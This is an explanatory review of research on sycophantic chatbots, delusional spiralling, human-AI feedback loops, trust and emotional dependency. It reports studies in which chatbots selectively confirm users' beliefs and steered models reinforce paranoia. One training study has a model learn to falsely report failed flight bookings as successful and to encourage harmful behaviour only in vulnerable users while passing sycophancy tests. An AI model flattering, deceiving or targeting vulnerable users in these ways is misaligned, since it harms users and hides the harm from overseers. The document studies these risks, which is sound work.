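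The chatbot in this example doesn't respond to changes in her opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one that does. The paper aims to explain delusional spiralling, in which long chatbot conversations leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. One case it cites is that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. So that poor reasoning couldn't explain the result, the researchers simulated an ideal Bayesian, a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to whatever she hears.

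She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, much like the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it gives the report that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if that report is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
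4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A naïve user assumes that every report is an honest random pick. Each report against vaccines therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a surplus of 12 such reports takes her from 50% to over 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

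With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), almost no conversations spiralled. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of conversations spiralled. The chatbot is not trying to mislead her, and it reinforces true opinions just as readily. But if she happens to voice a few doubts early, the replies strengthen them, so she voices doubts more often and receives more such replies. To isolate this effect, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, whatever she had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

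Forbidding false reports reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention.

Chandra and colleagues then let the user know everything about how the chatbot might behave except the value of π, which she had to infer from how often its reports matched her opinions. Spirals became much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from 0.6 upwards, because such constant agreement is easy to detect. The user then discounts what she hears and stays near 50%, so she avoids delusion but learns little about vaccines. For this informed user, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that invented them, probably because selection leaves fewer signs. Torres continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering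 him.

The researchers present the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. She does set the limit for reasoning, but she has nobody else to ask and no other source to read, and she never gets bored and leaves. Someone who reasons less well but can talk to other people might resist the chatbot better.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, although it feels like confirmation. Only 5.9% found the rule with the chatbot's default behaviour, compared with 29.5% of those who saw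 random even numbers. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic. The task took about five minutes and nobody had anything at stake, so a wrong guess in it is very different from a delusion, but the results show that real people can mistake selected examples for independent evidence.

### How people and chatbots reinforce each other

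People can also absorb an AI system's bias when it isn't flattering them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) is an early demonstration. The researchers asked 50 people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces were a poor guide to how people would answer, favouring the more common answer made its predictions more accurate.

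A new group then judged faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. Over six blocks of trials, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% to 61%. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such shift. The AI's stronger bias was one reason for the difference, and people's view of AI was another. When Glickman and Sharot labelled human answers as coming from an AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49% to about 55%. In a separate task, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

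This was one pass through the loop, from people to a machine and on to other people. Nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers, and it did not adapt to anyone, whereas a chatbot can adapt to its user within minutes.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper suggests that a user and a chatbot can form a similar loop, in which the chatbot adapts to the user's beliefs and tends to validate them. The user takes the validation for an outside opinion because the chatbot sounds confident and seems knowledgeable and kind, then brings the strengthened belief back into the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk in people whose condition already affects how they weigh evidence, such as those with psychosis, who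 may reach firm conclusions from very little evidence. Isolation adds to the risk by removing chances to check a belief with someone else.

To illustrate the mechanism, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a missed lunch invitation, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. More paranoia in a message from either side predicted more in the other's next message. However, some of the chatbot's instructions told it to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that this model adapts to a paranoid user, but it can't show whether a person would adapt to the model, because no human took part. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

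*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name because, in the classic cases, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who does not have the illness, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it does not challenge the mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues say that by a chatbot's "beliefs" they mean only the role it plays.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that chatbots and users influence each other, using the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. A serious objection to the idea of a feedback loop is that the chatbot may only echo the person. People worked radio and television into their delusions long before chatbots existed, and some users might have become just as ill without a chatbot. To test this, the study assumed that each delusional message made further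 ones more likely from either side, with an effect that faded over time. A statistical model in which the chatbot influenced the person fitted the logs significantly better than one in which it only echoed them. The person's effect on the chatbot was strong but faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on the person started weaker and lasted longer. On average, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

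If that is right, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages keeps a delusional conversation going even when the user's certainty wavers. But the timing of messages can't prove cause, because a worsening illness could affect both sides of the conversation. These 19 people were also far from typical, since most came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

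#### What happens when the chatbot starts out harmful

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, studied the chatbot's side of the loop by making models worse on purpose. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes, to strengthen up to eight harmful traits. These included reinforcing paranoia, playing down distress and romanticising attachment to an AI. Another model then scored the replies to messages about mental health from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). These are the average scores for the milder of two versions of the steering:

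| Model | Normal, single reply | Normal, 20 turns | Steered, single reply | Steered, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The normal models scored about the same in the single-answer and 20-turn tests, while the steered models did much worse over 20 turns, and their scores dropped after the second turn. A single-answer test would have understated the problem. AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, would have missed it altogether, because the steered models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1.5% of the requests.

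The gap between the single-reply and 20-turn results may come partly from the material, because the two tests used different sets of messages. Steering can also make a model's text less coherent, which would itself lower the scores. In Qwen3-14B, coherence fell from 93 out of 100 in single replies to 78 over 20 turns. The Llama result is more convincing because coherence hardly changed, from 93 to 92.

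The experiment also contains no true feedback loop. The researchers fed the chatbot an existing message one sentence at a time, so its replies could not affect what the user said next. The decline therefore shows harm building up in the chatbot's replies without the user getting worse.

### When users' ratings train the next model

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of the slowest of the three loops. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what users liked, then repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when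 it had failed.

In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies. These users discussed temptations such as drugs or violence with the model as they would with a therapist, and background notes hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on it. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. No one had programmed the model to look for weakness. It learned to treat the two groups differently because that earned the most approval from both.

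Harm of this kind is hard to find. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved test scores without removing much of the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

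These users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance which of them would reward harm. Later evidence makes it more plausible that real users would reward it too. In experiments that Batista and Griffiths review, people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use such models again. Anthropic has also found that users of a deployed chatbot gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

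The GPT-4o episode affected users in general, so it is not evidence that a deployed model has learned to single out a vulnerable minority of them. The tests that Williams and colleagues tried would not have detected such a model.

### What weakens the loop?

A feedback loop can level off. If the man's suspicion rises by one point, the chatbot's next reply might be half a point more suspicious, and that reply might raise his suspicion by half of that, or a quarter of a point. The next round adds a sixteenth, and the total rise levels off at about 1.33 points, a third more than it would have been without the loop. His suspicion would keep growing only if each round added at least as much as the one before.

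Nobody has measured these quantities well in ordinary users. Experiments have shown that an AI system's output can change people's judgement and confidence within one sitting, and the work with students' histories shows that a user's past can change a model's replies. The evidence that a person's strengthened belief draws a stronger reply, which then strengthens the belief again, comes from simulations and the 19 chat logs. None of these experiments followed real people and a responsive chatbot as they influenced each other over weeks. Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions to test this would be unethical.

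Evidence from outside the conversation is the best-understood way to interrupt the feedback loop, at least in theory. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. Outside evidence can move the user out of the delusional state only if it is strong enough to overcome the reinforcement from the conversation, so a mild correction may have no lasting effect.

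Timing also matters, because the later criticism comes, the more confidence remains after it. The woman with the business idea was 78% confident after five agreements. If a friend in the trade then says the idea is weak, and she thinks the friend is four times as likely to say this about a bad idea as about a good one, her confidence drops to 47%. After only two agreements, the same remark would have returned her to 10%.

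Other people can supply such evidence without being asked, so withdrawing from them is dangerous. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, and so lost the people best placed to contradict it. However, Mehta and colleagues note that directly disputing a delusion often fails.

Time away from the chatbot may also help. In the 19 logs, the effect of a delusional message faded within a few turns unless another one renewed it. When Glickman and Sharot's participants worked alone, they lost their slight initial bias towards "more sad" after the first block of trials. Boredom should help too, by ending conversations before the effects add up, but none of these studies measured it.

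A chatbot can also slow this feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot found that people who worked with an accurate algorithm made more accurate judgements themselves, and improved further with practice. The improvement was as large as the distortion caused by a biased algorithm.

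## Does trust in a chatbot grow with use?

Recent experiments suggest that, at least for factual advice, people often trust a chatbot from the first conversation and rely on it less only when something outside the conversation shows them that it was wrong. This differs from the classic account of trust in machines, in which trust builds gradually. A new operator at a chemical plant, for example, watches an automatic valve closely, sees it work, and watches a little less the next day. If people treat chatbots the same way, the most experienced users will be the easiest to mislead, and tests on newcomers will understate the danger.

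### The stepwise account and an older rival

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the stepwise account to Bonnie Muir, who proposed a "hierarchical stage model" of trust in automatic machines in the 1980s. In this model, trust grows each time the machine performs well, extends to more tasks, and shrinks after failures. Muir and Neville Moray later named three dimensions of this trust, which *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) lists as predictability, dependability and faith. For example, a plant operator learns what an automatic valve does, comes to rely on it, and eventually lets it handle a situation he has never seen it face.

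High trust can lead to automation complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and performing badly as a result. It affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when the system is very reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* gives the extreme case of systems that fail once in ten million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Each check takes effort and finds nothing, so people stop checking and then miss the rare failure. This account fits the man who stopped looking up his blood-pressure pills after fifty sensible answers, and experienced users who approve an AI agent's actions without checking them.

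An older rival theory, described in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), is that people tend to start by assuming a machine is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes an error. Psychologists call this assumption the perfect automation schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often end up underestimating how reliable an imperfect machine is. On this theory, people's trust should be high on the first day and stay high until they notice a mistake.

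Chatbots may encourage this early trust more than valves do. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people judge a chatbot partly by its conversational form, which can hide errors and uncertainty, so they trust it sooner and with less regard for its accuracy than they would trust a factory machine.

### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people's reliance on an adviser changes with its record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

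In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, which let the researchers measure how often people switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

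The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
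| 3: GPT-4.5, participants sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, participants mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another person, participants mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people got no feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on whether they followed its advice. In the second experiment, they were as likely to follow an adviser that had just been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. The fifth question in the first two experiments was one the participant was very unsure about, and about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

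The third experiment was a harder test, because the adviser had to persuade people to abandon a correct answer they were, on average, 95% sure of. Chance would account for only about 3% of switches. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The bad adviser's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance, but people showed no sign of having learned to avoid that adviser.

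Reliance was also high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. By the fifth conversation, after a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

#### Why a high starting point matters

A standard formula shows why good and bad records can have such unequal effects. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how someone should revise their estimate of an AI system's accuracy:

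new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's starting estimate, S is the weight they give it, measured in past answers, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers they then see. Suppose someone starts at 80% and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers. Four correct answers raise it to 12/14, or 86%, while four wrong ones lower it to 8/14, or 57%. If nobody tells them which answers were right, c and f are both zero and the estimate stays at 80%, however many conversations they have.

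The formula also suggests that "lost rather than gained" is slightly too strong, because trust can still grow where there is room for it. In the third experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of people who had seen its successes confirmed and only 38% of those who had not, a large gap for groups of about 50 people. The fourth experiment also compared the final conversation with first conversations in which GPT-5 was equally likely to argue for a true or a false answer. On that comparison, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%, although the result weakened with a different baseline. Confirmed success seems to build trust, much as Muir's model predicts, but repeated use without confirmation did not.

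#### Noticing an error without distrusting the adviser

Many people who received no feedback still rejected bad advice. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Yet by the fifth conversation, this group relied on both advisers equally. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

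Trust and reliance also diverged when people did receive feedback. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. They also rated "it made errors" and "someone told it to mislead me" as about equally likely, although only the second was true. A user who mistakes manipulation for error in this way might forgive a shopping assistant for a poor recommendation when it was steering them towards a sponsored product.

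A person's own knowledge gave some protection against false arguments. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to yield to a true argument than to a false one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point. This protection is probably weak in ordinary use, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

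#### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A good record helped GPT-5 far more than it helped the human advisers. GPT-5's success in the last conversation was 35 points higher after a perfect record than after a mixed one. For human advisers, the difference was 6 points and not statistically significant.

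These advisers were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than human experts. The researchers had also told them which answer to defend, whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One adviser defended a correct answer by saying that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might well still have a low opinion of their judgement.

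People may learn from a chatbot's record without forming anything like a relationship with it. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. These hints were much less persuasive than conversation, but when participants received feedback, a good record also made hints more effective (25% followed the always-right hints and 6% the always-wrong ones).

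The experiments' results may not apply to everyday use. Five short chats in one sitting are a poor substitute for a year of using ChatGPT, and participants had no money at stake. The only participants who received no feedback were students. The models were also instructed to argue for assigned answers, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental and may be easier or harder to spot.

### Five days of relationship advice

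*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Google DeepMind team, tested how trust in a chatbot changes over five days of advice about personal relationships, where there is rarely a right answer. The 992 participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions: one that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, and one that began with a profile based on a long questionnaire.

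The study tested whether personalisation would make people feel closer to the chatbot, rely on it more and tell it more. For the most part, it did not. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness all rose at much the same rate in all three groups, by about 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points over the five days. For closeness, this is a modest change, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation between participants.

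These increases look like the growing trust that the stepwise account describes, but participants had little chance to find out whether the advice was any good. They came to see the chatbot as more competent, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, which suggests that familiarity with the chatbot explains part of the increase. The trial can't confirm this because it had no group that went without a chatbot. People might have given higher ratings by the fifth day just because they had grown used to the study.

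#### What people told the chatbot

Participants rated their conversations as slightly deeper and more intimate each day. The researchers had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. These disclosures increased in every group, and faster among people using the version that remembered earlier conversations. These people did not report being more open than the others, so they may have disclosed more than they realised. However, the difference in average disclosures between this group and the one without personalisation narrowly missed statistical significance.

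#### Whether they relied on it too much

On the last day, participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn a bonus for each plausible one. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing bread. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. The researchers ran this test only once, so it can't show whether five days of use had made anyone more or less careful. It also measured reliance on suggestions for using a paperclip, which may not predict well whether someone would follow bad advice about a serious personal decision, such as leaving their husband.

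After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel intrusive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise may have changed how it wrote. Willingness to take advice then rose in all groups, most steeply among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

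#### What they thought chatbots were for

After the five days, participants were also more accepting of people asking chatbots for advice (up 0.17 points), care (0.45) and friendship (0.47), and of people sharing intimate information with them (0.74). Participants had spent the five days asking for advice, yet their acceptance of this rose the least, perhaps because many already thought it acceptable.

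By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the groups, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile. The researchers speculate that a chatbot with a profile of its user may seem more obviously a machine, and so be harder to use as a substitute for a friend. If they are right, a company's choice of memory system could affect how people treat one another.

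### When trust and use move separately

In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people used a language model for a single writing task. Their average trust in the model rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. Reliance depends on both. *Understanding Is Key* describes earlier research in which people left a task to a machine when they trusted it more than themselves. A writer can therefore come to rely more on a chatbot without trusting it more, if she loses confidence in her own writing. In *Authorship Drift*, though, the people who trusted the model most lost the least confidence in themselves.

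Trust can also fall when people aren't told the right answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong but came with persuasive explanations. Average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 out of 7 over the series, a small decline given that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

The decline was small partly because people could spot some errors much more easily than others. On easy questions, they gave wrong answers a trust score of 3.7 and right ones 5.0. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and health (5.1 against 4.8) and in business, but were suspicious of them in mathematics, law and history. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after ten detected errors in a row.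 That result is partly circular, because they counted an error as detected whenever someone gave it a low trust score, and distrustful people will give long runs of low scores.

#### Using a chatbot they know to be unreliable

Even people who lose trust in a chatbot may not stop using it. Beacock and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. One business owner had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it kept telling her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in bigger ways, including in leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said this couldn't break their trust because they "never had it in the first place."

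Beacock and colleagues argue that these users were weighing what the chatbot let them do against the consequences of its errors, so models based on trust can't fully explain their behaviour. But the study recruited people who were still using chatbots every day, so it would have missed anyone who had given up after a disaster with investors.

People behaved similarly with older machines. *Understanding Is Key* describes operators in a simulated pasteurisation plant who turned to unreliable automation when they couldn't manage by hand. Using a tool with known faults can be sensible if the user checks its work or has no better option. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals' trust in an AI system grew even though they recognised its imperfections.

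#### People who do not update

Feedback on an AI's accuracy does not always change how much people trust it. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change.

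On average, people adjusted their estimates about half as much as the formula above recommends. This average includes cases where people did not change their estimate at all. When they did change it, the adjustment was close to the recommended size, although excluding the cases with no change necessarily raises the average. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome surprised them.

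The people who never changed their estimates began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, at roughly 30 percentage points. They ended just as far away, while the others narrowed the gap to 21 points. Neither knowing about AI nor enjoying hard thinking predicted who would keep the same estimate on a task. Some may have changed their minds without bothering to move the slider, so the study can't prove that they learned nothing. It does suggest that showing people a chatbot's mistakes will leave many of their stated beliefs unchanged.

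People's confidence in their own judgement may affect their trust in a chatbot more than their technical knowledge does. Beacock and colleagues found that people who doubted themselves often deferred to the chatbot and blamed themselves when it performed badly. One woman repeatedly revised the same email with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time. People who blame themselves for a chatbot's failures don't treat those failures as evidence against it.

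### Growing trust or uncorrected trust?

For factual advice, the evidence suggests that trust starts high rather than growing with use. People relied heavily on chatbots in the first conversation, repeated use alone barely changed this, and reliance fell when they learned of errors. There is some evidence that trust grows with use for personal advice and writing, but only over minutes or days. Nobody has shown that this growth continues for months, and growing attachment over four weeks of use would not show that people believe the chatbot's answers more.

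One serious objection is that participants' high initial trust may come from earlier use of chatbots. Few American students now use a chatbot for the first time in a laboratory. A student who has had two years of good answers from ChatGPT may trust any fluent adviser from the start, and an experiment that begins today will miss the period in which that trust grew. To test this, researchers would need to follow people from their first use of any chatbot, but people who have never used one are becoming hard to find.

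Whether trust grows depends mostly on whether users find out about mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a user notices one error in five. She sees two mistakes and concludes that it is 98% accurate. If she then checks half as often and notices only one, her estimate rises to 99%, although the chatbot hasn't improved. Complacency can therefore increase trust without any new evidence of competence.

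How many errors a user notices depends on the subject. If a program crashes or a cake fails to rise, the user learns fairly quickly that something went wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may arrive long afterwards, and that other causes can obscure it. An applicant who doesn't get the job can't tell whether the chatbot's cover letter was to blame. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

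Users also have trouble judging answers to difficult problems, because checking an answer may take as much skill as finding it. In a small study of students and staff at a German university, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) found that belief in the answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points on the hardest of four mathematics problems. Only 23 people took part in that round, so the figure is rough.

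Relationship advice may be the hardest to judge by its results. If a woman follows a chatbot's advice to confront her sister and the two stop speaking, she never learns what would have happened if she had waited. She may also ask the same chatbot what went wrong, but it has only her account of events.

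## How does dependency on a chatbot form?

People can become dependent on a chatbot without trusting it more. A person may doubt its advice and still miss its company, or know that it makes mistakes and still struggle to write a report without it. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. Users may keep wanting conversations that they enjoy less and less. They may start to find other people hard work compared with a chatbot that always seems understanding. One comforting exchange may make someone more likely to turn to the chatbot the next time they are upset. People who hand a task to a chatbot also stop practising it. Experiments support part of each explanation, though the effects were mostly small and measured over minutes or weeks. No experiment has followed people from their first conversation to a dependency that damages their lives.

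### Wanting more while liking less

The main explanation for emotional dependency comes from addiction research, which distinguishes liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, so a man who enjoys a new café goes back, and stops going if the coffee gets worse. But people can also want something they no longer enjoy much. A gambler may feel little when he wins and still think about the next bet all day. In milder and much more common cases, such as heavy phone use, the activity does no direct damage but takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

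If the same thing happens with chatbots, a woman might find her evening conversations increasingly repetitive, yet find it harder to go an evening without one. A researcher who asked only how much she enjoyed them would conclude that her attachment was fading. Researchers have to measure liking and wanting separately, and more than once, to detect the problem.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from people who call themselves addicted to chatbots, of which 197 mentioned symptoms. In 55% of those 197, chatbot use dominated the person's thoughts, in 23% the person had tried and failed to cut down, and in 19% they felt bad when they couldn't use it. One user sometimes cried over the time spent on something imaginary, but kept going back because it felt good, and ended up lonely again.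 People who post in these forums are an unusual group, and their accounts can't show what caused the problem.

### A four-week trial with an adjustable chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate in ordinary users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the national population by age, gender and race, talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

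The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers made it more or less relationship-seeking by activation steering, the technique that Chia and colleagues used to strengthen harmful traits. They trained a pattern of numbers, v, on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, then added it in varying strengths to the model's internal activity, h:

steered activity = h + λv

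The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved normally. With positive values it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. With negative values it became formal and impersonal. Written instructions can produce similar styles, but users can undo the effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In a test that simulated such requests, the steered model's style hardly changed, while the style of models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

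The researchers randomly assigned each person one value of λ. They also randomised whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Most of their results compare the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

#### What happened to liking and wanting

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the impersonal ones in the first session, but 4 points higher by the twentieth. About half of this change came from ratings of the relationship-seeking versions, which fell by 0.17 points a session as people tired of them, and the rest came from ratings of the impersonal versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

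Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and rose faster when the chatbot was more relationship-seeking. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot. The early excitement also fades in a healthy friendship, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

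By the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. People in the comparison group had only one session, and which version they used made no significant difference a month later, so the change in intentions seems to depend on repeated use.

Liking and separation distress both peaked at the moderate warmth setting, λ = 0.5, and fell at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that mentions its childhood may put people off in a way that a merely friendly one does not.

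#### What happened to well-being

The month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on the emotional score and 0.04 on the social score. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out an average effect of 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version of the chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

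The topic mattered a little more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. They also came to rely on the chatbot more, and the difference between the two groups grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

#### How far this amounts to dependency

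Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). When they compared relationship-seeking chatbots on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding ones on policy, the estimate was one more person in every 11.

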